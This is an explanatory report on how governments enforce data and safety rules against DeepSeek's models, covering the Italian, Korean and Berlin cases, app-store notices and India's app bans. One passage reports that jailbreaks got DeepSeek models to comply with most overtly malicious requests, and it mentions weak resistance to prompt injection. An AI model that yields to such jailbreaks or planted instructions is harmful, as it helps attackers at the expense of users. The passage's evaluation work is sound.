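# How states enforce safety and data rules on AI models built in rival countries

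## How a foreign AI model reaches users, and who can be ordered to act

Governments in many countries now regulate artificial intelligence (AI) models built by companies in rival states. Some rules protect personal data, some require testing or documentation, and others bar a product from public offices or from the entire market. These rules are harder to enforce than rules on domestic companies because a foreign developer may have no office, staff or bank account in the country regulating it.

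DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, has tested these rules in an unusually large number of countries. In January 2025 it released R1, a model it said matched OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost, and within days its chatbot app topped Apple's US download chart. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) records complaints or regulatory action in 13 European countries by mid-February, and bans on government devices in the United States, Australia, Taiwan and elsewhere. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees at the time, and it had no establishment in the European Union. What a government can do about such a model depends largely on how the model reaches users.

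### Weights, inference and other basic terms

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Inference means running the finished model on a user's input (the prompt) to produce an answer. It usually requires powerful processors, and the prompt must be sent to wherever they are. Where a user's data goes depends mostly on who runs the inference and in which country.

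A hosted service is a model that runs on the provider's servers. Users reach it through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send prompts to the model and receive the answers automatically. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. DeepSeek runs a hosted service from China. It has also published its weights under the MIT licence, and it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The licence lets anyone use, change and resell the weights as long as they keep the copyright notice.

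Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Distillation trains a second model on the first one's answers, so the second gains some of the same abilities without containing any of the original weights. A model made by either method is a derived model. An intermediary is a company between the developer and the user, such as an app store, cloud host, model repository or network operator. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own work or product.

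### Five routes to the user

The table sets out the routes for a model like DeepSeek's. The "regulating state" is the country that wants its rules to apply.

| Route | Where prompts go | Who controls the model | Who has assets or staff in the regulating state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or website | Straight to the developer's servers (for DeepSeek, in China) | The developer | App stores and network operators; usually not the developer |
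| Developer's API, inside another company's product | Through that company to the developer's servers | The developer; the other company controls only its product | The company that built the product, if it is local |
| Local cloud host running the weights | To the host's servers | The host | The host and its customers |
| Weights that a firm downloads and runs itself | Nowhere outside the firm | The firm | The firm |
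| Product built on a derived model | To whoever runs the product | Whoever modified or runs the derived model | The seller, if it is local, and the deployer |

The DeepSeek app sends users' data to China without an intermediary. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it directly collects, processes and stores personal data there, and names its Hangzhou company as the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is used. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *DeepSeek* (2025), written for corporate clients, that the policy at the time also let the company train on what users typed and share data with advertising and analytics partners. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the full text of prompts was also going to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, until DeepSeek blocked the transfers in April 2025.

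When a foreign model reaches users through an app, regulators can act against the companies that deliver the app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) sought to have DeepSeek removed from German app stores by sending notices to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which operate the stores. Removing an app from stores does not block access through a website, however. In January 2025, Italy's regulator found that the DeepSeek app was gone from Italian stores, but the website still worked, as did the service for people who had already registered.

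With the API, the user may never see DeepSeek's name. If a French company builds a customer-service assistant on it, customers type into a French website, and the company's software forwards the text to DeepSeek for inference. Under DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), the company that builds the application is the controller of its users' personal data. It must tell them how it handles the data, have a legal basis for passing the data to DeepSeek, and take responsibility for the application. This helps a regulator because there is a local company with legal duties of its own. The terms are less favorable to that company, since Chinese law governs the contract, any lawsuit goes to the court for the Hangzhou company's registered office, and DeepSeek caps its liability at the past twelve months' fees.

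The company that regulators need to address can change. In its earlier API terms, DeepSeek (2025) described the platform as jointly owned by a Hangzhou company, a Beijing company and their affiliates. The 2026 terms mention only the Hangzhou company.

A local cloud host can download DeepSeek's weights, run them on its own servers and sell access. DeepSeek then receives no prompts and cannot update the host's copy or switch it off. In early 2025, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, proposed hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff to keep AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, off office computers.

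The law can define a host either as a supplier of the model or as a company that only rents out computers. Under an older DeepSeek licence, listed in the public catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, offering the model as a hosted service counted as distributing it. A legislature could adopt or reject this definition, and its choice would decide whether the host, the easiest company to reach on this route, has any legal responsibility for the model's behaviour. The host's ownership also matters. A Chinese cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt counts as a local host in the table, but Beijing can put pressure on its head office.

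A firm that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines keeps its prompts in-house. Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* notes that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but that the standard configuration requires a setting that permits arbitrary code to run. The firm has to assess that risk itself. A regulator faces a great many separate deployers, and nobody keeps a register of them. It can most easily reach those already subject to government requirements. In August 2025, for instance, the University of Idaho applied US Energy Department requirements by prohibiting DeepSeek, including downloaded weights, on department-owned devices.

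Derived models are the hardest to trace. Christakis counts more than 1,000 of them in a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and reports that Protect AI found some variants able to run arbitrary code as soon as a user loads them. Developers can also derive a model without using the downloaded weights, because DeepSeek's API terms expressly allow customers to train other models on the answers they receive. A product built this way contains none of DeepSeek's weights and sends DeepSeek nothing once it is finished. It may still fall under a ban, because the order for US civilian agencies extends to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek", according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). It is not obvious how much DeepSeek a product must contain for those words to apply.

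### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into two powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules, including rules that cover conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience by inspecting premises, seizing assets or collecting a fine. International law gives states fairly wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but strictly limits their power to enforce those rules there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it.

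The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a foreign AI company that regulators may struggle to compel. Article 3(2) extends the regulation to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, or monitor their behaviour there. The Berlin commissioner applied this to DeepSeek, whose app worked in German and had a German description in the app stores. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator in January 2025 that the GDPR did not apply to it, and every data-protection authority that considered the argument rejected it. A year later, Italy's ban was still formally in force, but DeepSeek had not moved European users' data out of China and was doing business as before in most of the world. If a European authority had fined DeepSeek, collecting the money would have required assets in Europe to seize or a Chinese court willing to help, and courts do not generally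 collect another state's fines.

A state has practical leverage over a developer with offices, staff and revenue there, because the developer could lose them. This is why the United States could threaten TikTok in a way that Italy could not threaten DeepSeek. A developer with none of these may still depend on intermediaries that have them, or may want to stay in the market.

The last of these probably explains part of what happened in South Korea, where DeepSeek suspended downloads at the regulator's request, appointed a local representative, changed its practices and was back in the app stores within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj also list two other likely factors. The Korean regulator had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, which gave it a reputation, and Korean rules tie foreign companies to their local business units. A single case cannot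 show which factor mattered most. The EU also requires a representative, under Article 27 of the GDPR, and DeepSeek met this requirement in May 2025 by appointing Prighter, a Vienna firm that acts for foreign companies. The appointment gives regulators and users an address to write to, but it does not add to DeepSeek's property in Europe.

### Data obligations and safety obligations

Foreign models are subject to two kinds of rules. Data obligations govern what personal data a company may collect, where it goes, who can read it and when the company must delete it. Safety obligations govern the model itself, and cover testing before release, documentation of how the developer trained it, resistance to misuse and the reporting of serious incidents. *DeepSeek*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity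 among the safety obligations in the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. These apply to general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products) that are powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

The main concern about data is that the Chinese state could access it. According to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020), Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) obliges any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and intelligence agencies may demand that help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called these obligations ill-defined and open-ended. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) has warned American firms that China's newer security laws widen official access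 to data they hold there. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek promises to use appropriate safeguards for transfers where the law requires them, but reserves the right to share data with public authorities. The Berlin commissioner found DeepSeek's evidence of equivalent protection unconvincing. The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the US order by saying that China "consistently opposes the overstretching of the concept of national security". Article 7 is evidence of a legal power, but it is not evidence that anyone has used that power to read DeepSeek's chat logs.

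Running the weights on local servers stops prompts from going to China but may do nothing for safety, because the model answers exactly as it did before. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, showed this in 2025 by running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. Christakis reports that 17 well-known jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its refusals) got DeepSeek models to comply with 94 to 100 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 5 to 12 per cent for American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. A US agency has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but private security firms found similar weaknesses. WithSecure ranked DeepSeek's R1 17th of 19 models for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides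 instructions in text that the model reads.

Tests of a model's answers don't detect security failures in the service that runs it. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet, containing more than a million lines of chat histories and access keys.

Some safety duties can pass to whoever runs the weights. A German cloud host could test R1, put filters around it and report incidents, and a German authority could order it to. Only the developer, however, has the information needed to document the training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records that DeepSeek has published nothing about how it crawls the web for training data, and that a public question about the name of its crawler went unanswered. The EU's AI Act also exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, though CSIS considered it unsettled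 whether R1 qualifies.

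## Data-protection orders against a developer with no local office

European and South Korean regulators could act against DeepSeek under existing laws, because the GDPR and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act applied to companies abroad. By the end of January 2025, the Italian and Korean authorities had both written to the company in China to ask what it did with users' data. DeepSeek rebuffed the Italian authority but cooperated with the Korean one.

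### How the GDPR applies to a company abroad

Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR covers companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. Under Recital 23, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, authorities look for signs that the company intends to serve people in the EU, such as a local language or currency, or references to European customers. These signs are less useful for chatbots than for online shops, because a language model can answer in Italian if its training text included Italian, whether or not the developer wanted Italian users.

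Article 27 of the GDPR requires a developer with no EU office to appoint, in writing, a representative in a member state where some of its users are. The exemption for occasional, low-risk processing would not cover a chatbot with millions of users. Regulators can still take action directly against a developer that has appointed a representative.

Large foreign technology firms usually have a main office in one EU country, and that country's data-protection authority leads on cross-border cases. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so every national authority can investigate it separately. In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement. Christakis and Raj report that the board also saw a need for a "quick response team".

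Article 31 of the GDPR requires companies to cooperate with a data-protection authority on request. An authority that finds a breach can use Article 58(2) to warn the company, order it to change its practices, or limit or ban its processing of personal data. A company that ignores such an order risks a fine under Article 83(5) of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €20 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Failing to cooperate or to appoint a representative carries a lower maximum of €10 million or 2 per cent.

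### Italy's ban

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's Hangzhou and Beijing companies on 28 January 2025. It cited a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy in its press release, *IA* (2025). It asked what personal data the companies collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what data had trained the model and, if the companies had scraped personal data from the web, how they had informed the people concerned. QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported that the companies had 20 days to answer.

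The companies answered the next day, and the Garante set out their reply in its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). They said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their handling of personal data. If they really had not offered the service in Italy, Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR would not have covered them.

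On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app was gone from the Italian stores but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, but it blamed large-scale cyberattacks and said registered users could log in as usual, so the limit was unrelated to Italy. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy. It did not go through the signs of intent in Recital 23, and access through a website is weak evidence by that standard. The app's earlier presence in the Italian stores was better evidence, since its withdrawal showed that DeepSeek had offered it there.

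The Garante found that the companies had failed to cooperate, had published a privacy policy only in English, had not given a legal basis for each use of data, and had appointed no representative. It also held that storing the data in China breached the security duty in Article 32. It imposed a "definitive limitation" on processing the data of people in Italy, effective as soon as the companies received the order. This was an urgent measure while the Garante completed its investigation, despite the word "definitive". The Garante warned the companies of fines under the GDPR and a criminal penalty under Italian law if they disobeyed. In a press release the same day, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it called their reply entirely insufficient.

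To comply with the ban, DeepSeek would have had to turn Italian users away, and it did not. The only visible change was the removal of its app, which happened before the ban. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), recorded that DeepSeek had removed the app voluntarily and that its web chat had been open to people in Italy since November 2023. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the ban, AGCM officials gathering evidence could still chat with DeepSeek in Italian.

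The Garante's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in January 2026, and there has been no public sign since then that the regulator has lifted it or fined the company.

### South Korea's suspension

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) emailed questions to the company on 31 January, the day after Italy's ban. A week later the commission urged the public to be careful with the app and said it was also seeking cooperation through diplomatic channels, as Asia Business Daily reported in *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*. On 10 February DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm, Bae, Kim & Lee, as its domestic agent. According to Fortune (2025), the company acknowledged that its consideration of Korean privacy law had been "somewhat lacking".

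Meanwhile the commission's own analysis had found that user data was going to ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It recommended a suspension because it judged that the necessary changes would take a long time. DeepSeek removed the app from Korean stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, but the website stayed open, much as in Italy. Apps that people had already installed also kept working. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* quotes Nam Seok, who led the commission's investigation, as saying that the nature of the internet made it difficult to block the website and installed apps.

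The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or asking their permission. Nam pointed out that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). He objected to the lack of notice and consent in DeepSeek's case.

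The prompts had gone to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and the user interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required the prompts.

The commission also found that users could not stop DeepSeek from training on their prompts, and that the company barred children under 14 but did not check users' ages. The privacy policy, available only in Chinese and English, listed keystroke patterns and rhythms among the data DeepSeek collected. DeepSeek replied that it had written this before deciding what to collect, and that it had never collected keystroke data.

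DeepSeek had already fixed much of this during the inspection. On 17 March it gave users a way to opt out of training, and on 28 March it submitted a Korean privacy policy. It also introduced an age check. According to Christakis and Raj, it repaired security weaknesses too, including in the access controls around its development systems.

When the commission finds a clear breach, it can issue a correction recommendation. Accepting one within ten days has the same legal effect as receiving a binding order, and the company must report on its compliance within 60 days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* lists the corrections for DeepSeek: establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine, and publish the privacy policy in Korean. Nam stressed that the suspension had been DeepSeek's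 own decision, so the company could decide when to end it.

The app returned on 28 April. DeepSeek's new policy for Korea named the four foreign recipients, three in China and one in the United States, and let users refuse the transfer. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company partly accepted the recommendations. The commission had not yet verified that the prompts at Volcano Engine were gone, and an official said that it could do so only after receiving the relevant materials. Even with a cooperative company, the regulator could not inspect servers in China and had to rely on documents. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists a further finding on the suspension and the corrective steps, which the commission issued on 27 November 2025 during the final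 round of a competition for good administrative practice.

### DeepSeek's dealings with other European authorities

DeepSeek eventually cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, than with the Garante. The AGCM opened a consumer-protection case on 2 April 2025 and sent notice to the company, but received no response. On 16 June it published the notice in its weekly bulletin, as its procedural rules allow. DeepSeek asked to see the case file in late August and attended a hearing in September. It submitted its formal offer of commitments, *Formulario impegni* (2025), through the Milan office of the law firm Fieldfisher.

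The case concerned hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. DeepSeek's only warnings were in English and told users that the answers were "for reference only". The AGCM considered this insufficient. DeepSeek undertook to:

- display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, and another on the registration page;
- add a notice to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
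- translate its terms of use into Italian and show them to anyone with an Italian IP address;
- train its staff in Italian consumer law, and work to reduce hallucinations through better data filtering, further training and web search.

On 16 December 2025 the AGCM made these commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out. A breach could bring a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches could lead to a suspension of business for up to 30 days. The AGCM recorded that DeepSeek had no offices outside China, so the AGCM would face the same difficulty as any other authority in collecting a fine. In April 2026 it announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* that permanent warnings had been added to the services of DeepSeek and of two companies that had settled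 similar cases, Mistral and the operator of Nova AI.

The settlement is hard to reconcile with the Garante's ban, because the AGCM was improving a service for users whose data the Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process. The AGCM's decision does not mention the ban. The AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be the first version of DeepSeek's site made for a particular country. Detecting Italian visitors and addressing them in Italian is the kind of evidence described in Recital 23, yet DeepSeek had denied any plan to enter Italy. A third Italian body, the communications regulator AGCom, argued that the case belonged to it under the EU's Digital Services Act because DeepSeek worked like a search engine. The AGCM rejected that view.

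The Greek data-protection authority also got a result on a narrower point, the appointment of an EU representative. A civil-society group, Homo Digitalis, asked it to investigate DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, and the authority issued an interim ruling on 21 May. A week later DeepSeek reported that it had appointed a representative in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its inquiry the next day.

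Most of the other European inquiries have no published outcome. Ireland's regulator asked for information in January 2025, and Christakis and Raj found no public follow-up. Luxembourg, Poland, the Netherlands and Lithuania warned users directly. After DeepSeek did not comply with a request in May 2025, the Berlin commissioner turned to the app stores.

In February 2025 DeepSeek added a section for European users to its policy, which later versions expanded with a table giving a legal basis for each use of data. But Christakis and Raj observe that as of December 2025 the European terms still did not clearly offer an opt-out from training, which Korean users had received in March.

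### Why South Korea obtained more than Italy

A local representative does little by itself to explain why a developer complies. DeepSeek chose to name its Korean agent, so the appointment may have resulted from its willingness to cooperate rather than caused it. It has also had an EU representative since May 2025, and that did not lead it to comply with the Italian ban. Local lawyers made negotiation easier. DeepSeek did not answer the first notice from the AGCM, Italy's competition authority, but by September the law firm Fieldfisher was drafting commitments for it.

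DeepSeek may have cared more about South Korea than about the EU. The commission's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said in March 2025 that the company considered the Korean market important, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). Market size cannot be the reason, since the EU has many times South Korea's population. DeepSeek was also growing quickly without relying on Europe, with downloads rising 960 per cent worldwide in the nine months after R1's release.

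The Garante used the same kind of order to ban ChatGPT in March 2023, when OpenAI also had no establishment in the EU. It lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of training. The order succeeded, probably because OpenAI wanted European customers.

Christakis and Raj give weight to the Korean commission's reputation in explaining why DeepSeek gave in to it. Besides the order to destroy AI models, IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, lists investigations by the commission of Apple, Meta, Alipay and AliExpress. But the Garante had a similar reputation. It had banned ChatGPT, and it fined OpenAI €15 million only a month before it wrote to DeepSeek, so a tough record can't explain why DeepSeek gave in to the Korean commission and not to the Garante.

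The Korean procedure was gentler. DeepSeek agreed to a pause, fixed the problems during it and decided when to return, whereas the Garante went from questions to a ban in two days. But the ban cannot have caused DeepSeek's refusal, because the company had already denied that EU law applied. It sent that denial within a day of the Garante's questions, in the week its app went viral. It took ten days to respond to the Korean questions, and by then it had seen the Italian ban. It published its first European privacy supplement on 14 February, the day before it suspended downloads in South Korea. DeepSeek may have cooperated more with South Korea partly because Italy had asked first, before the company had worked out how to deal with regulators.

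Whether DeepSeek complied probably depended most on what each authority demanded. South Korea asked for disclosure, consent, an age check and the deletion of some prompts, the AGCM for clearer warnings, and Greece for a representative. DeepSeek met these demands, which did not require it to move its servers out of China or give up users in any country. The Garante told it to stop processing Italians' data and objected to storage in China itself. Berlin asked it to withdraw its apps, stop the flow of data to China or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did not comply with either. Five authorities are too few to prove that the demands made the difference, and DeepSeek might also have refused the Korean commission if the commission had ordered the data out of China.

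### Collecting a fine from an absent company

Ireland fined TikTok, which has offices and revenue in the EU, over data transfers to China. DeepSeek has no offices in the EU and offers its chatbot for free.

The clearest precedent is the case of Clearview AI, an American company with no EU office that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order. The Dutch authority fined the company a further €30.5 million in 2024. The authority said that Clearview did not appear to have changed its conduct after the earlier fines, and that it was investigating whether the company's directors could be personally liable. Directors can be easier to reach than their company, since they may travel to Europe or own property there.

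The Garante collected €37.7 million in fines in 2025, but *Privacy*, by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, gives no separate figure for companies abroad, so the total does not show how often they pay. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000. *AI*, also by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, lists the company's late appointment of an EU representative among the violations. A company that wants to keep its European users has a reason to pay an amount like that even if nobody can force it to. DeepSeek would have less reason to pay €20 million, particularly if paying did not end the ban.

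## Removal from app stores and blocking by networks

DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Italian and Korean stores. The Berlin data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked it to do the same in Germany, and when it refused she turned to Apple and Google. Both companies have subsidiaries, staff and revenue in Europe that a government can reach. Most phones get their apps from Apple's or Google's store, and a handful of network operators connect most households to the internet, so a government that can command these companies can cut most people off from a service without the developer's help.

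Enforcing rules through app stores and networks is difficult because they have usually broken no rule themselves. A store can inspect an app's code and description, but it cannot see what happens to users' data on a server in China. A government can ask the store to decide whether to remove the app, as Berlin did, or order its removal, as India did with 59 Chinese apps in 2020.

### Notices and orders in EU law

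Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they believe is illegal. The act's definition of illegal content includes information that is illegal only because of a related activity. On that reading, an app can be illegal content because of how its developer handles personal data.

The adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, requires a notice to explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, identify the sender and include a statement of good faith. The service must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender its decision and how to challenge it.

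A service that receives a notice under Article 16 does not have to agree with the sender. The pressure to remove content comes from Article 6, which protects a hosting service from liability for other people's content as long as it does not know that the content is illegal, or acts quickly once it does. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent service could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". An advertisement for a counterfeit handbag may pass that test. The complaint against DeepSeek depends on whether Chinese law protects Europeans' data as well as the GDPR does, which is hard to answer without such an examination. Apple and Google could therefore argue that they were still protected from liability after receiving Berlin's notice.

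A regulator's notice has no special force under Article 16. Article 22 lets national authorities certify "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in spotting illegal content. Platforms must handle these organisations' notices first but still make the decision themselves.

Article 9 of the DSA standardises orders to intermediaries but does not give any authority the power to issue them. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10) — Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, a court or authority must base an order on other EU or national law, and the intermediary must report whether and when it carried the order out. A data-protection authority would need to find the power in another law. The GDPR is an awkward basis because its corrective powers apply to controllers and processors (companies that handle personal data on a controller's behalf), and Apple and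 Google are neither when someone chats with DeepSeek.

Germany's DSA coordinator, the Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste (2026), recorded 19 orders against illegal content in its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*. State media authorities issued 13 of them, the gambling regulator four and the police two. None came from a data-protection authority. Recipients reported how they had carried out ten of the orders, and three others faced court challenges. The count is incomplete because the reporting portal was new and authorities do not have to report some orders in criminal cases.

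### The Berlin case

At the start of 2025, several German state data protection commissioners jointly asked DeepSeek's companies for information to establish whether DeepSeek was sending European users' data to China. They later sent a second letter. The *8. Jahresbericht des Landesbeauftragten für Datenschutz nach der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2026), by Bremen's commissioner, describes the exchange.

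On 6 May 2025 Kamp gave DeepSeek three options: withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop the transfers, or meet the GDPR's conditions for them. The EU has not recognised Chinese data protection as equivalent to its own through an adequacy decision, so DeepSeek needed appropriate safeguards under Article 46, such as contracts that give users enforceable rights. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that German users would have such rights, or effective legal remedies, in China.

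After DeepSeek refused, Kamp could have fined it but chose not to because she could not enforce the penalty in China (Matussek, 2025, *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*). Fines are the normal penalty for breaching the GDPR, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* called a block a novelty.

On 27 June Kamp reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA. She had coordinated this with the commissioners of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen and informed the DSA coordinator.

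Six weeks later, the DeepSeek app was still in both Google's and Apple's stores, according to *Google keeps DeepSeek on German app store, spiting data protectors* (2025), Ground News' summary of a Euractiv report. *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025), in the youth magazine Pulse-Z, quoted Google as saying, "We don't intend to remove the app." Apple had not responded to Berlin by then.

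Apple later refused to block the app as well. Kamp's annual report, the *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, records both refusals and announces a complaint under Article 20 of the DSA and, if that fails, a possible dispute-settlement procedure under Article 21. There is no public record of an outcome.

Neither procedure can force the stores to act. Under Article 20, the company that made the decision reviews the complaint, with qualified staff supervising, and must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Under Article 21, the complainant chooses a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide and up to 180 in highly complex disputes. The platform pays the fees if it loses, but the body cannot impose a settlement. The act preserves the right to go to court at any stage. A German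 court would then have to decide whether a store must remove an app because of what its developer does with data abroad.

Kamp could also argue that the stores had mishandled her notice and so broken the DSA themselves. Such complaints go to the coordinator in the country where the platform is established, which for Apple's and Google's European stores is Ireland. In 2025 the German coordinator forwarded 255 complaints to other member states, 237 of them to Ireland. The German coordinator warns users on its complaint form that it cannot have illegal content removed. The DSA's penalties, such as the €120 million fine the European Commission imposed on the social network X in December 2025, punish platforms for breaking their own duties. A store that answers a notice properly but disagrees with it has probably not broken its duties.

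Berlin would have had a stronger case if it had first obtained a binding decision against DeepSeek. Kamp's published accounts describe a finding and a request, but no formal ban like Italy's. A ban or court judgment would have reduced the stores' need to assess Chinese law themselves. The stores also had a commercial reason to resist, since many other apps send data to China and accepting Berlin's argument would have invited similar notices about them.

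DeepSeek did reply to the German authorities' joint letters with a long submission on the substance. At the end of 2025 the Bremen office was still evaluating it, and talks with the commissioners were continuing. Kamp called the notice a pragmatic way to use Europe's digital laws together. The notice took little effort to send, but it has not led to the app's removal.

### India's order of June 2020

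On 29 June 2020 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology announced that it was blocking 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, WeChat and UC Browser. Two weeks earlier, 20 Indian soldiers had died in a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed Himalayan border. The ministry cited complaints that apps were secretly sending users' data abroad and called the apps a threat to India's sovereignty, defence and public order.

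The ministry used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government order any intermediary to block public access to online information on grounds such as national security. Under the act, intermediaries include telecom companies, internet providers and online marketplaces. An intermediary that disobeys faces a fine, and those responsible face up to seven years in prison. In an emergency the government can issue the order before hearing from the affected companies, but an official must put it before a review committee within 48 hours.

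Apple and Google removed the apps from their Indian stores, and network operators blocked the services. TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India, also cut off access for people who already had the app. Its owner, ByteDance, had a reason to obey because it had offices and employees in India. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021, after the companies had answered its questions, and ByteDance then cut most of its Indian workforce.

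India's Supreme Court had upheld section 69A in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, partly because the law requires written reasons. But the blocking rules keep requests and the action taken on them confidential, so in 2020 the public saw only a press release and a list of names. Unlike Berlin, which explained its legal case but could not compel the stores, India compelled them without publishing a reasoned decision that outsiders could test. The United States has also put binding duties on intermediaries, threatening app stores with penalties for carrying TikTok, and China orders its own networks to block foreign services.

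In April 2019 the Madras High Court told the Indian government to stop downloads of TikTok because of its effect on children. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores until the court lifted its order later that month, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. ByteDance told the courts it was losing up to $500,000 a day. Removal from stores alone can therefore hurt a company that depends on new users and advertising in the country.

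A blocking order names products, so the government has to add to the list as new ones appear. In July 2020 India blocked another 47 apps that it described as clones or variants of the first 59, and by the end of the year its list had reached 267. The additions included PUBG Mobile, a game distributed by the Chinese company Tencent. Its South Korean publisher, Krafton, released a separate Indian version in 2021, which the government blocked in 2022 and allowed back in 2023. A government that banned the DeepSeek app would similarly have to decide whether to block products built on DeepSeek's models and sold under other names.

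### What removal leaves in place

App store removal, network blocking and a developer's own refusal to serve a country leave users different ways to reach a service. The table shows how each measure affects a service like DeepSeek's.

| Measure | Installed copies | Website | API inside another company's product | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from one app store | Keep working, usually without updates | Open | Works | Still usable |
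| Blocking by network operators | Stop, unless the user gets round the block | Closed, unless the user gets round the block | Works if that company's servers are abroad | Still usable |
| Developer turns away users in the country | Stop, unless the user hides their location | Closed, unless the user hides their location | Depends on whether the developer also cuts off business customers | Still usable |

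Removal stops most new installations but not all. Android users can install apps from other stores or directly from a file. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival stores on iPhones since 2024. After removal, existing users may also stop receiving security fixes, which matters for an app whose developer had to repair security weaknesses during the Korean inspection.

Network blocking goes further than removing an app because it interferes with the connection to the service. A network operator can set its DNS servers, which look up websites' addresses, not to return the service's address, but users can get round this by choosing another DNS server in their settings. The operator can also block traffic to the service's numerical addresses, though this may cut off unrelated websites that share them. More elaborate equipment reads the website's name at the start of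 each connection and blocks connections to the service. A virtual private network (VPN) gets past all of these by sending the user's traffic, encrypted, through a server in another country. The operator sees only a connection to the VPN, which it would have to block separately.

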